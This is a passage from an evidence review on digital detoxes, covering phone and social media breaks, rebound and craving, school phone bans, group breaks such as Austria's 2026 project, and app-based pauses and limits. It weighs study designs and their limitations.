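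After the cap ended, Collis and Eggers found no difference in social media use between the groups (p = 0.668). Their figure is an average over a whole term, so a reduction that lasted only a week or two, as in the Austrian trial, would barely change it. The students' use was also so low at the start that they had little to cut.

Switching to another app could explain both why use returned and why it did not rise above its earlier level. If students kept up with their friends on WhatsApp, they had little to catch up on afterwards. They also kept picking up their phones whenever they needed company or news, so the cap may have done nothing to weaken that habit. Collis and Eggers did not measure how often students checked their phones, which would have helped test this.

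### Craving during a break

Stopping an addictive drug often brings withdrawal, which includes low mood, anxiety and stronger craving. If phones or social media worked the same way, a break might leave people more attached than before. The evidence for this is weak, though most of the studies that measured craving are small and have no control group.

Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, asked 51 students at Durham University to give up social media for a week. They deliberately recruited some people with signs of problematic use, and a third of the sample scored above a proposed cut-off for disordered use. Three times a day, the students reported on their phones how much they wanted to use social media at that moment.

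Only 7 of the 51 students stayed off social media completely, but average use fell from 208 minutes a day to 35. Craving did not change significantly during the week or afterwards, and students with more problematic use were no more likely to report a rise. Before and after the week, the students also did a task in which they could press a key rapidly to earn a few seconds on social media. They worked no harder for it after the week away, which is useful evidence because it does not rely on self-reported desire.

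Use in the three full days after the break, when a backlog of messages or a pent-up craving should have had the most effect, was 146 minutes, or 30 percent below the starting level. The study had no control group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Only 35 students answered enough of the daily questions for the analysis of craving. Wadsley and Ihssen acknowledge that the students may also have used social media just enough to keep craving away, and cite an earlier week-long study by Stieger and Lewetz that did find an increase in craving.

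In *Digital Detox*, Wilcockson, Osborne and Ellis (2019) had students at Lancaster University give up their phones entirely for 24 hours. The students put their phones in sealed evidence bags, which they could tear open in an emergency, but nobody did. Of the 45 people who began the study, 36 completed all four sessions. *Corrigendum to 'Digital detox'* (2020) corrected a data-entry error in the published craving scores.

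| When students answered | Original craving score | Corrected craving score |
|---|---|---|
| A week before | 29 | 94 |
| Just before giving up the phone | 85 | 85 |
| After 24 hours without it | 99 | 99 |
| A day after getting it back | 67 | 67 |

The corrected figures show a statistically significant rise in craving from 85 to 99 during the day without a phone, but 99 was not significantly higher than the 94 of a week earlier. The original figures had suggested that craving more than tripled between the first session and the end of the phone-free day. The day after students got their phones back, their craving was lower than at any other time. This is the opposite of what a lasting increase in attachment would produce, although people may also give milder answers when they fill in the same 37 questions for the fourth time. Mood and anxiety did not change significantly.

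The length of the break may matter. *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone*, which tested cutting phone use by an hour a day for 14 days, describes how people who cut back typically go through an initial phase of craving. Adding half an hour of daily exercise seemed to ease the negative symptoms in that phase. Walsh and colleagues mention a small diary study in which 19 people gave up their phones for ten days and reported less craving by the end.

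Castelo and colleagues measured mood by text message four times a week and found a similar pattern. People with the block felt gradually better over the two weeks, while those still waiting for it did not. These results are consistent with a craving that appears in the first day or two and then fades. But they come from different studies with different people, and researchers would need to measure craving daily in both a treatment and a control group to confirm the pattern.

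If the pattern is right, the length of a break matters. Someone who ends a break after one day does so while craving is near its highest and may conclude that life without a phone is hard, while someone who lasts two weeks may find it has become easier. The pattern would also fit the opposite price changes after one week and four weeks without Facebook.

### Cutting down compared with stopping

Few people manage to stop completely, so a smaller cut might be a better way to change later use. Brailovskaia, Delveaux and colleagues tested this in *Finding the "sweet spot" of smartphone use* (2022). For one week, 200 smartphone users in Germany gave up their phones, 226 used them an hour less per day than usual, and 193 carried on as before. All answered surveys one month and four months later.

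In a press release, Ruhr University Bochum (2022) reported that people who had cut their phone use by an hour a day for one week were still using their phones 45 minutes a day less after four months. This figure compares people only with their own starting level, so it doesn't by itself show how much of the drop the week caused. The paper's supplementary tables give the results for the other groups.

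| Group | Change in reported use after four months (minutes a day) | Difference from the control group at four months |
|---|---|---|
| No phone for a week | 38 less | 25 less (significant) |
| One hour less a day for a week | 45 less | 16 less (not significant) |
| Control | 15 less (not significant) | |

The control group also reported a fall in phone use, and the people who cut down by an hour had started with somewhat higher use than the controls. At four months, the gap between these two groups was 16 minutes, which could have been due to chance. Only the people who had given up their phones completely were using them significantly less than the controls. After adjusting for starting levels, cutting down produced the larger reduction, about 30 minutes compared with 22 for stopping. The two treatments did not differ significantly, so the data do not show that either works better for later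 phone use.

Brailovskaia and colleagues prefer cutting down to stopping mainly because of the wellbeing results, but their evidence that it works better is weak. At four months, people who had cut down were more satisfied with life than the controls and had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, while those who had stopped did not differ significantly from the controls on any of these measures. But when the researchers compared the two treatments directly on these outcomes and on healthy habits, only physical activity differed significantly.

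As Walsh and colleagues point out, all the phone-use figures in this experiment come from memory, which makes the reductions less certain. There is also reason to doubt that habit alone could explain such a lasting effect. In the paid phone study, the remaining reduction shrank by about a third every three weeks, even though people had cut down for three weeks instead of one. At that rate, only about a tenth of it would be left after four months. A real reduction of 25 minutes would therefore need another cause, such as people learning that they could do without certain apps or changing their phone settings.

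A partial limit is more practical in that more people can keep to it, at least when the phone enforces it. In Ghent, 25 of the 35 students stayed within their 30 minutes, while a quarter of Castelo and colleagues' participants kept the internet blocked for most of the two weeks, and 7 of the 51 Durham students stayed off social media throughout their trial. The comparison is only suggestive because these trials differed in many ways besides the strictness of the rule. The Austrian students, whose limit relied mostly on their own efforts, did less well than those in Ghent, although their limit also covered the whole phone.

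### Do detoxes lead to overuse?

None of the trials described here supports the popular claim that people who take a digital detox go on to overuse their devices by 20 to 30 percent. For each trial, the table compares how much people used their phones or social media after the break with how much they would have used them if the claim were true.

| Trial | Use before (minutes a day) | Use after | Use if the claim were true |
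|---|---|---|---|
| Castelo and colleagues, all phone use | 314 | 265 | 377 to 408 |
| Pieh and colleagues, all phone use in the first week after | 285 | 226 | 342 to 370 |
| Maerevoet and colleagues, social media | 84 | 80 | 101 to 109 |
| Wadsley and Ihssen, social media in the first three days after | 208 | 146 | 250 to 270 |

The control group in Ghent, which took no detox, was the only group whose use rose by between 20 and 30 percent, from 80 minutes to 103. If those students had taken a break in May, with no comparison group, the same increase would have looked like clear evidence of a rebound.

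Collis and Eggers came closest to finding overcompensation. The students whose use they capped spent more total time on their devices than the control group, but this happened while the cap was in force, and they spent the time on other things. The larger experiments don't show overcompensation either. In both the paid phone study and the 2020 Facebook and Instagram study, participants used the restricted apps less than the control group for weeks after the restriction ended.

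Averages could still hide a brief binge, or a minority of people who react differently. Wadsley and Ihssen cite a 2011 study by Sheldon and colleagues in which people gave up Facebook for 48 hours. Those who felt most cut off from others during the break tended to use Facebook more afterwards. The break may not have caused the increase, since people who feel cut off without Facebook may already rely on it more. Still, the result suggests that researchers looking for a rebound should start with people who lose contact with their friends during a break.

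## School phone bans and breaks taken as a group

People who give up social media on their own can lose touch with friends who stay on it. A school phone ban takes phones away from a whole class at once, so no pupil is the only one offline during lessons. By May 2026, at least 37 US states had laws or policies restricting phones in schools. Most research on these bans is about grades, behaviour and mental health. Few studies have measured whether pupils under a ban use their phones less over the whole day, and the results differ.

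### How a ban differs from a paid break

The Facebook experiments involved a single break, after which participants returned to the platform. A school ban ends every afternoon and starts again the next morning, so any after-effects would appear in the evening. Pupils may spend longer on their phones then if messages and unwatched videos pile up during lessons, or less if going without weakens the habit of checking.

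A ban is also compulsory, so it includes the kind of people who refused to leave Facebook for the money offered in 2018. It also includes pupils who see nothing wrong with their phone use and may resent or break the rule.

How much phone use a ban can prevent depends on how much happens at school. Telzer and Burnell (2026), in *Smartphone Use During School Hours and Association With Cognitive Control in Youths*, collected hourly iPhone records from 79 pupils aged 11 to 18 in the southeastern United States. The pupils used their phones for an average of 2.2 hours between 8 am and 3 pm, which was 28.5 percent of their daily total of 7.8 hours. Over a week with five school days, that comes to about a fifth of all their phone use, which is the most that even a perfectly enforced ban could remove.

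In the same records, pupils aged 11 to 14 used their phones for about 12 minutes of each school hour, compared with 23 minutes among those aged 15 to 18, a difference of about 80 minutes over a seven-hour day. The two groups' use did not differ significantly in the evening, which hints that the younger pupils were not making up for lost time after school. Nor did it differ significantly on days without school, which suggests that the younger pupils weren't simply less interested in their phones.

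This was not a study of bans, and the younger group had only 28 pupils. Telzer and Burnell also measured the two age groups in different years. The result makes full compensation after school look less likely, but it can't show what a new ban would do.

### Collecting phones in Indian classrooms

In *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance*, Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen (2025) report a randomized trial with nearly 17,000 students at colleges and universities in India. Some students had to hand in their phones during class, and the others could keep them.

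Handing in phones raised grades by an average of 0.086 standard deviations. Students with weaker grades, first-year students and those outside science and engineering gained the most. Observers making unannounced visits saw less chatter and disruption in the classrooms without phones.

Wellbeing did not change significantly, and students reported slightly more fear of missing out. The researchers also did not find a significant change in students' digital usage, so the trial gives no sign that removing phones from class made students use technology more or less in general.

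Students who had handed in their phones became substantially more supportive of restrictions than students who had kept theirs. They also saw more benefit in the restrictions and had less desire for unrestricted access. Sungu and colleagues suggest that bans could therefore be self-reinforcing, because people who have experienced one are more willing to continue it.

Students can support a classroom phone rule without becoming less attached to their phones. A student may like the quieter lessons and still check her phone as soon as class ends. She may also welcome a rule for the whole class that she would never follow alone, since a shared rule removes the disadvantages of being the only person without a phone. The trial took place in higher education, so its results may not carry over to children, whose schools often restrict phones during breaks and lunch as well.

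### Comparing schools before and after a ban

Most other evidence on bans is quasi-experimental. Governments or head teachers decide which schools ban phones, so researchers have to find a fair comparison. They often subtract the change in schools without a new ban from the change in schools with one. If test scores rise by three points in schools with a new ban and two points in the others, researchers would credit the ban with one point. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. That assumption would fail if, for example, a school hired a stricter head teacher at the same time as it banned phones.

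Abrahamsson (2024), in *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health*, used this approach for Norwegian middle schools, which introduced bans in different years. After a ban, girls had nearly 60 percent fewer consultations with specialists for psychological problems, and their average grades rose by about 0.08 standard deviations. Bullying fell among girls and boys. These are large benefits for a rule that covers only school hours. However, health and school records don't measure how long pupils spent on their phones, so the study can't establish whether the girls used them less at home or only had calmer school days.

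Figlio and Özek (2025) studied Florida's school phone ban in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*. Because the state's rules applied widely, the researchers compared schools where phone activity had been high before the ban with schools where it had been low and the ban would change less. Suspensions rose in the first year, especially among Black students, and then began to fall. Test scores improved by roughly one percentile point in the second year, and unexcused absences fell.

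The pattern in suspensions is the best evidence from these comparisons that early resistance fades. However, suspensions depend on teachers as well as pupils. They could fall because pupils accept the rule or get better at hiding their phones, or because teachers stop punishing every breach. The phone data came from school buildings, so they don't measure phone use at home in the evenings.

The largest American comparison is a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, described in Scientific American. It covers more than 40,000 schools between 2019 and 2026 and compares those that lock phones in magnetic pouches until the end of the day with those that don't. Students and teachers reported higher wellbeing in the years after their schools adopted the pouches, but average test scores and attendance did not change. The unchanged test scores are a reason not to expect Florida's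 gains everywhere.

Pupils in the pouch schools also reported no less online bullying. That is unsurprising if much of it happens after school, when they have their phones back. The paper used school records, GPS data and surveys. None of these sources directly measures how many minutes a pupil spends on a phone at night, although pupils can report it in a survey.

### Does use after school make up the difference?

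For *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use*, Goodyear and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools, 20 with restrictive phone policies and 10 with permissive ones. During the school day, pupils at the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones and about 30 minutes less on social media. But there was no clear difference in total use on weekdays or at weekends. Average wellbeing scores differed by about half a point on a scale from 14 to 70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

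If total use really was the same, pupils at the restrictive schools must have spent about 40 minutes more on their phones outside school. But total use varies so much between pupils that a study with 30 schools could miss a real difference of 40 minutes. Schools may also adopt strict rules because their pupils are especially keen on their phones, in which case the pupils might have used them even more without the rules. The study compared schools at one point in time, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

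Phone use appeared to fall in Austria after the country introduced a nationwide school phone ban. The PROMISE Project at the University of Vienna surveyed 8,177 young people in 2025, after the ban was introduced. Those surveyed used their phones about 30 minutes a day less than young people had in 2024. Average life satisfaction rose from 5.36 to 5.52, and the share reporting depression fell from 15 to 12 percent.

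If the ban caused the whole reduction, pupils did not fully make up at home for the phone time they lost at school. But the difference between the two years could also reflect other changes, such as new apps, public concern about phones and differences in who answered the survey. The national ban covers the lower secondary years, so researchers could check whether use fell more among those pupils than among older ones.

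| Study | Comparison | Result for total phone or digital use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sungu and colleagues, India | Random assignment | No significant change | Phones removed only in class |
| Goodyear and colleagues, England | Strict and permissive schools at one time | No clear difference | Schools chose their own policies |
| PROMISE Project, Austria | The year after the ban with the year before | About 30 minutes a day less | Other changes between the years |

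None of these studies shows the rebound some parents fear, in which pupils who go without phones all day use them more in total. The English results are compatible with pupils making up all the lost phone time, which would leave total use unchanged. The studies also don't show what happens when a ban is lifted for good or when pupils leave a phone-free school. Those are the closest equivalents to the end of a Facebook break, and they would reveal much more about later attachment than a normal evening does.

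### The collective trap

A break taken by a whole group might have different effects from a break taken alone, because part of the value of social media comes from other people being there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a working paper based on experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, students said they would need $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it, and $47 to do the same with Instagram.

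The researchers then asked students how much they would value having everyone in their network, themselves included, deactivate together. The average student was now willing to pay $28 for a joint deactivation of TikTok and $10 for one of Instagram. Many students therefore used a platform they would have preferred nobody to use.

Suppose a student would rate her month at 100 if nobody had Instagram, 90 if everyone including her had it, and 40 if everyone except her had it, and that each point is worth a dollar to her. She would need at least $50 to quit by herself, because that would drop her from 90 to 40. She would pay up to $10 for everyone to quit, because that would raise her from 90 to 100. An experimenter who asked only how much she would need to be paid to quit by herself would conclude that Instagram was worth $50 a month to her, even though its existence makes her $10 a month worse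 off.

The student in the example stays because leaving alone is worse than staying. She has no craving and makes no mistake, so this is a different problem from habit or self-control. A tool that helps her keep to her own limits would not help much, but an agreement with her friends might.

Because of the trap, a group break may end differently from an individual one. Fewer messages and plans pile up during a group break, so people have less to catch up on. Friends can also find other ways to spend time together, which one person can't do, and they may keep doing so after the break.

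If a group returns to a platform after a shared break, each member's old reason for using it returns too. A student who enjoyed the month offline will again be left out if she stays away. Whether a group break produces a persistent reduction may therefore depend on how many people stay off in the first days, when everyone is watching what the others do. Of two classes with the same initial attachment and the same break, one could go back to its old use and the other settle at a lower level. This part of the argument is untested, because Bursztyn and colleagues measured what students would pay for a shared break, not what they did after one.

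### Austria's three weeks without phones

The largest attempt at a group break took place in Austria from 4 to 24 March 2026. The public broadcaster ORF and the education ministry invited schools across the country to repeat a project from the year before, in which the biology teacher Fabian Scheck and 69 pupils gave up their smartphones for three weeks, at home as well as at school. ORF had filmed the first project.

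Reports differ on the size of the three-week smartphone detox. *Austria sends 70,000 kids on a three‑week smartphone detox* (Adams, 2026) gives a rounded figure, while *They never knew a world before smartphones. Could they survive without them?* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives 72,000 children in five countries. When the results came out in June, *Handy aus, Kopf frei* (Schilly, 2026) reported more than 45,000 participants from Austria, Germany, Switzerland and the Italian province of South Tyrol. The higher figures may count pupils who signed up.

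The experiment had a control group, but pupils were not randomly assigned. Oliver Scheibenbogen, the psychologist who led the research, describes two treatment groups and one control group in the slides for a May lecture, *Die Dosis macht das Gift* (2026), which also cover the 2025 project. One treatment group gave up smartphones completely and the other cut down. Participation was voluntary, and the lighter version allowed up to an hour of screen time a day, according to Tut gut!'s guide for teachers, *Das Wichtigste in Kürze zum Online-Talk mit Fabian Scheck* (2026). Pupils who volunteered may have been more willing to change than those who carried on as usual.

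Schilly reports that two-thirds of participants lasted all 21 days and that younger pupils did better than older ones. Sleep problems fell by more than 20 percent, and depressive symptoms also declined. The improvements were strongest among pupils who gave up their phones entirely, which may be because a complete break works better or because the most motivated pupils chose it.

Expectations are a bigger concern here than in most of the paid experiments. In its guide, Tut gut! advised teachers to motivate pupils by telling them about benefits such as better sleep, less stress and better concentration. Pupils then answered questionnaires about some of these benefits. Tut gut! also warned in the guide that some pupils might have headaches, restlessness, irritability and cravings for about a week. In the 2025 project, 29 percent of participants had reported such withdrawal symptoms in the first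 week, but someone who has heard this warning may blame an ordinary headache on the missing phone.

There is little evidence on later use. Scheibenbogen reports that the 2025 project lastingly reduced screen time for 25 percent of participants, or about 17 pupils if the figure covers all 69. The slides don't give the length of the reduction or the number of control pupils who also cut down, and some people's use falls in any group. The teachers' guide for the 2026 experiment mentions a third round of tests, which could serve as a proper follow-up if it took place long enough after the pupils got their phones back.

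Markus Michelitsch, the head of a Viennese secondary school, took part in the 2026 break with two of its classes. Three months later, he gave a less hopeful account in an interview with Boehmer (2026) in *Schuldirektor*. He said that surprisingly few pupils had struggled or dropped out, and that pupils had played games and gone for evening walks. But he said many fell back into old habits as soon as they had their phones again, and in June many had as much screen time as before. This is his impression, not a measurement, but it matches the Austrian trial of a two-hour limit, in which students' phone use was back near the control group's within two weeks.

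Michelitsch himself was checking the news much less. A teacher in Bregenz told Schilly that she had deleted Instagram and never reinstalled it. Adults may find it easier to keep such changes than students, whose social lives depend more on what their classmates are doing, but two teachers are too few to establish this.

### What a shared break felt like

Salome, 16, told The Star's reporter that she usually felt she had to keep texting her boyfriend about small things. During the project he knew she couldn't, so she no longer felt obliged to. A teacher at the school in Bregenz said that during a week of skiing, even pupils who weren't taking part forgot to collect their phones in the morning. When most of a group stops using phones, the others seem to have less reason to use theirs.

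Not everyone had that support. For Niki, 16, the hardest part was being unable to contact friends, and he had to ask his best friend to call the others and arrange meetings for him. Özlem, 11, was annoyed to be the only person at home without a phone while her parents and brother were on theirs. Even when a class takes a break together, each pupil can still be isolated in the evening, when family and friends from elsewhere are online.

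The shared break also didn't prevent a backlog. Johanna, 17, came back to more than 70 messages on Snapchat, but put the phone down instead of answering them. Niki checked what he had missed on Instagram and TikTok and found that "it wasn't much". A few days after the break, Johanna was carrying a book for train journeys and Salome still hadn't opened TikTok. These accounts come from 14 young people whom a reporter chose to interview, and they end three or four days after the phones came back. Judging by the trials with logs, that is too early to tell whether a reduction will last.

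A Danish trial may provide better evidence. In *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, Schmidt-Persson, Gejl and colleagues (2026) plan to randomize 80 groups of two to six friends aged 13 to 24. Half the groups will limit recreational phone use to an hour a day for four weeks, and use of televisions, computers and tablets to 14 hours a week. The researchers argue that asking one teenager to stop while close friends continue would be artificial, because young people's screen habits depend on each other. They also expect friends to help each other keep to the limits.

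The trial will track screen use with an app and send participants a questionnaire four weeks after the restriction ends. It could show whether friends who cut down together keep using screens less. But it has no group of people who cut down alone, so it can't by itself show that a shared break works better than a solitary one. That would require a third arm in which only one member of each friendship group got the limit.

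### Imposed and chosen breaks

When Michelitsch became head nine years ago, he opposed phone bans because he thought that forbidding something makes it more interesting and that children should learn to control themselves. He changed his mind after seeing pupils secretly film teachers and bully each other online. If his first objection is right, people forced to give something up will become more attached to it, an effect psychologists call reactance.

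Some evidence suggests that pressure can spoil a break. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Digital media breaks can improve well-being* (2026) describes research by Alicia Gilbert and two colleagues. People who were offline more than usual felt more energetic and more connected to others, but external pressure to unplug could backfire. This does not prove that choosing the break caused the better mood, because people decide for themselves when to go offline and may do so on days that are already going well. The study also measured mood, which may not predict how much people use their phones later.

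The Indian trial is a stronger test because it randomized which students faced a rule they had not chosen. Those students ended up wanting restrictions more, the opposite of what we would expect if reactance were the main response. Their fear of missing out rose slightly, but they seem to have considered the rule worthwhile despite this drawback. Florida's first-year rise in suspensions is also consistent with early friction followed by acceptance.

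A compulsory rule may be easier to live with than a voluntary one because it leaves pupils nothing to decide. Yara, a pupil in Bregenz who allowed herself 15 minutes of phone time a day, told Schilly that this lighter version was harder than she had expected because the phone was always there and she was tempted to scroll for longer. A pupil whose phone is locked in a pouch doesn't face that choice until the afternoon.

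For the same reason, a ban gives pupils little practice in limiting themselves. Participants in the paid phone study chose which minutes to give up, and part of the reduction lasted after the payments stopped. A pupil under a ban doesn't have to work out which uses matter or how to resist the rest. Nobody has randomly assigned pupils to an imposed or a self-chosen limit of the same size and then logged their use after the limits ended, so we have no direct evidence of which kind leaves people less attached.

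## Break reminders, pauses and time limits built into apps

Unlike school bans, the controls on phones and apps are largely voluntary. Users can switch on a break reminder, a short wait before an app opens or a daily time limit, and can usually get past any of them. Controls that act before an app opens have worked best. In one trial, a six-second wait cut teenagers' social media use by about a third. Reminders that appear during use have worked less well, and TikTok's seem to have led some people to use the app more.

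### TikTok's break reminders

TikTok can show users a message suggesting a break and lets them set a daily time limit. Marketing researchers Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan studied whether these features changed how much people used the app. According to the University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025), people who were less sceptical of advertising opened TikTok more often and stayed longer. More sceptical people largely ignored the reminders, and their use did not change significantly.

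Newman and Galvan call this the "digital detox paradox" and attribute it to trust. Less sceptical users thought TikTok was more authentic because it offered them a break, so they used it more. If that is right, a break reminder can strengthen people's attachment to a product by improving their opinion of the company behind it. The limit tool in the 2020 phone study also improved people's opinion of their phones, but it reduced how much they used them. However, researchers provided that tool, and most versions did more than make a suggestion.

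The university doesn't give the size of the increase. People who trust advertising may also differ from sceptics in other ways that affect how they respond. The study suggests that reminders can backfire, but it doesn't show how often they do. TikTok's daily time-limit reminders appear to have had minimal effect on teenagers, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), which cites a 2024 NPR report on lawsuit documents.

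### Reminders that users design themselves

Wellspent, an iPhone app, lets people design their own reminders. A user picks the social media apps that cause the most trouble, sets a daily budget for each, and chooses how long to scroll before the first reminder and how often it repeats. The reminder fills the screen and suggests an activity the user chose in advance, such as going for a walk. The user can dismiss it and keep scrolling.

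Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, randomly assigned 70 adults to get these reminders for a week or to carry on as usual. People in the reminder group could then choose whether to keep them for a second week, and most did. In the first week they received 19,522 reminders and left the app within a minute after 33 percent of them. The share was 34 percent in the second week.

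Participants averaged about 80 reminders a day in that first week, so many probably came in quick succession during a single visit. Some participants complained that a bug made dismissed reminders reappear. The 33 percent also includes people who were about to leave anyway. Mertens and colleagues give no matching figure for the control group, so the trial can't show how many of these exits the reminders caused.

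The main outcome was the score on a questionnaire about problematic social media use, such as use that harms work or studies. On its five-point scale, the reminder group's average fell from 2.58 to 2.32 and the control group's from 2.79 to 2.77. The main analysis found no significant effect (p = 0.05). The result became significant when the researchers adjusted for traits such as age and mood, but they don't consider it robust. Only 52 people completed the last survey, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

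The phones' own records are more encouraging. Daily use of the most troublesome app fell from 77 minutes to 46 in the reminder group and rose from 59 to 63 in the control group, and Mertens and colleagues estimate the effect at about 29 minutes a day. But these figures cover only 45 people, and the reminder group started 18 minutes higher. A group that starts high by chance tends to fall back toward the average without any intervention, so the true effect may be smaller. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* (Brockmeier et al., 2025) reports no significant overall effect on wellbeing, mood or stress in the same trial.

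### Why a reminder can fail where a delay succeeds

A break reminder appears during use, when the next video is already there and temptation is strongest, and people can dismiss it without effort. It may also tell them only what they already know. Zheng and Choe (2026), in *To Stop or Not to Stop*, define problematic phone use as a gap between intending to stop and carrying on, and a message that repeats the intention does little to close that gap. Any effect may also wear off quickly. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested gentle nudges using ordinary iPhone features, and people's old pattern of use began to return after a few days.

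A delay before the app opens works differently because the user hasn't started watching anything yet and has less to tear themselves away from. Tapping the icon also no longer brings an instant reward. Someone who opened the app out of habit has a moment to notice, and a passing temptation may fade, as with the delays for overriding a limit in the 2020 phone study.

### Six seconds before an app opens

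The best-studied delay comes from one sec, an app that interrupts users when they try to open apps they have chosen in advance. By default it shows a six-second breathing exercise, then asks whether they want to continue or give up. In 2023, David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen published a six-week field study of 280 users, who gave up 36 percent of their attempts when the pause appeared. TIME reported that app openings fell by 57 percent in total because users also tried to open the apps less often as the weeks went by, which implies that attempts fell by about a third.

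The researchers also ran an experiment comparing the effects of the pause's message, its delay and its option to cancel opening the app. The option to cancel had the strongest effect, according to *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024). Normally, a person who taps an icon by reflex lands in the feed and has to decide to leave, but a cancel button makes turning back as easy as continuing.

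Riedel developed the app, and one sec's website lists Grüning as its lead scientist, so tests involving others are valuable. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority worked with both men on a randomized trial in late 2024 but organized the recruitment itself. The trial covered 269 iPhone users aged 13 to 17, who averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media. After two weeks of normal use, each got one of three versions of the app for four weeks.

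| Version | What happened when a teenager opened social media | Attempts given up when asked | Change in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Every fifth time, questions about why they wanted the app and how they felt | 13.8 percent | Negligible |
| Planning | Every time, a request to set a limit of up to 45 minutes for the visit | 22.6 percent | 31 percent less |
| Waiting | Every time, a six-second wait | 27.6 percent | 36 percent less |

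All three versions let teenagers give up, so that option alone can't explain why waiting worked best. The Authority suggests that reflection had little effect because the questions appeared only every fifth time. But even when the questions appeared, teenagers gave up only half as often as they did after a six-second wait, so infrequency can't be the whole explanation.

The trial had no group without prompts, and it measured reductions against the teenagers' own earlier use. However, the reflection group's use barely changed over the same months, so the season, or simply being in a study, is unlikely to have caused the large falls in the other two groups.

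The delay reduced the number of visits by 59 percent, but the remaining visits were 40 percent longer. It therefore mostly removed quick checks, and it may also have led teenagers to save up what they wanted to do for one longer visit.

Teenagers in the planning group reached their own limit in about one visit in ten. The app then notified them that their time was up and required a small task, such as tracing a pattern on the screen, if they wanted to continue. They stopped 43.5 percent of the time and otherwise overrode the limit. This is higher than Wellspent's 33 percent, perhaps because continuing took some effort, although the two trials had different users and counted exits differently.

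Planning cut use by 38 percent among teenagers with many signs of social media addiction and by 23 percent among those with few, while the effect of waiting differed less between the two groups. Satisfaction with social media and general wellbeing did not change measurably in any group. About one in ten teenagers in the waiting group disliked the experience, often because they had wanted to reply to someone quickly.

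The app tracked only the social media apps that teenagers had connected to it on their phones, so some of their use may have moved to laptops. The trial also ended with the prompts still in place, so it doesn't show whether the teenagers' attachment to social media had weakened.

### When people switch the pause off

Haliburton and colleagues provide some evidence on what happens without the pause. They analysed the past records of 1,039 people who already used one sec, covering an average of 13.4 weeks each. These users gave up 33 percent of their attempts, close to the figure from 2023. Attempts fell steeply for about three weeks and then levelled off.

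People also gave up a smaller share of attempts over time. Haliburton and colleagues think this is because people were opening apps more deliberately, and several users described it that way. But people may also have got used to the delay, which one user said had become "redundant". The figures for later weeks also come only from people who kept the app that long. Anyone who had deleted it in frustration could not take part, because the researchers recruited through a banner inside the app.

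About a quarter of users stopped using the pause for at least two days at some point, most often starting on a Friday. When they switched it back on, they tried to open their chosen apps often at first, then much less within hours. Haliburton and colleagues conclude that the pause's effect ends when people stop using it. In the paid phone study, by contrast, part of the reduction continued after the payment ended.

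This is weak evidence that a pause leaves no lasting change. The app didn't record what people did while it was off, and many probably switched it off because they wanted to use social media more, for example on holiday. A better test would randomly choose which users lose the pause and then log their use.

### Choosing a target or being given one

A trial in India compared self-chosen with assigned targets for cutting adults' screen time, a comparison missing from the research on schools. Sharma, Somasundaram and Sachdeva's *Self-Selected Versus Assigned Target to Reduce Smartphone Use and Improve Mental Health* (2024) describes the plan for the trial, with staff and students at a business school. One group chose to cut their screen time by 10, 20 or 30 percent. A second group was assigned the average of the first group's choices, which turned out to be 14 percent. Both could earn about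 60 cents for each day they met their target. A control group received only information and reminders about the benefits of cutting down.

The payments lasted five weeks, and the researchers tracked screen time for four more. ScienceAlert reports the results for 149 people, published in *Social Science & Medicine* in 2026.

| Group | Change in daily screen time during the payments | Change after the payments |
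|---|---|---|
| Chose their own target (55 people) | 49 minutes less | 16 minutes less |
| Received a target (62 people) | 23 minutes less | 11 minutes less |
| No target (32 people) | 11 minutes more | 2 minutes more |

Compared with the control group, people who chose their target cut their use by 60 minutes a day during the payments and 18 minutes afterwards. Those who were given a target cut theirs by 34 and 13 minutes. Between 30 and 38 percent of the reduction therefore remained, much as in the first three weeks after payment in the American phone study. Choosing a target increased the daily reduction by 26 minutes during the payments but only 5 minutes afterwards, a difference too small to rely on with so few people in each group.

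Participants who chose their own targets also met them 11 percent more often. Part of this advantage may come from easier targets. If the average choice was 14 percent, they must mostly have picked 10 percent, so on most days they needed a smaller cut than the other group to earn the money. Easier targets don't explain why they cut their use about twice as much. Having a say may have motivated them, or they may have known better than the researchers how much they could manage.

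The trial suggests that having a say helps people cut down, but not that it makes the reduction last longer. Everyone had volunteered, so even the people who were given a target had agreed to try one.

### Limits that few people turn on

Apple and Google both include screen time tools in their phone software, but users can usually override the limits immediately. Some people in the study by Haliburton and colleagues had turned to the app one sec because these limits hadn't worked. One said, "I always just passed by that". Others had tried deleting apps and found it too drastic. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that strict lockouts work better than notifications but often frustrate users. It also notes that people abandon tools that don't adapt to their needs.

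Only about 5 percent of people surveyed for the 2020 phone study already used an app to limit their phone time. The Danish Authority suggests that people may not set limits because they underestimate their future use, as participants in that study did, and overestimate their self-control.

Defaults matter even for people who want help. Haliburton and colleagues found that 90 percent of users used the standard six-second delay in at least one of their settings, and some found the other options confusing. If a company leaves a pause off by default or hides it among many settings, it should expect few people to use it.

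The Danish trial comes closest to testing a pause that is on by default. Its participants were recruited through schools and a survey panel and received a gift card worth about €54, so many had probably not been looking for a self-control app. They still cut their use by about a third when they had to wait or plan. But they had agreed to take part, so they may have been more open to the idea than other teenagers. The trial also lasted only four weeks, and people might use such a feature for years. The Prudence Trust's *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (2026), a review of similar tools, found encouraging short-term results for small barriers to scrolling but little long-term follow-up.

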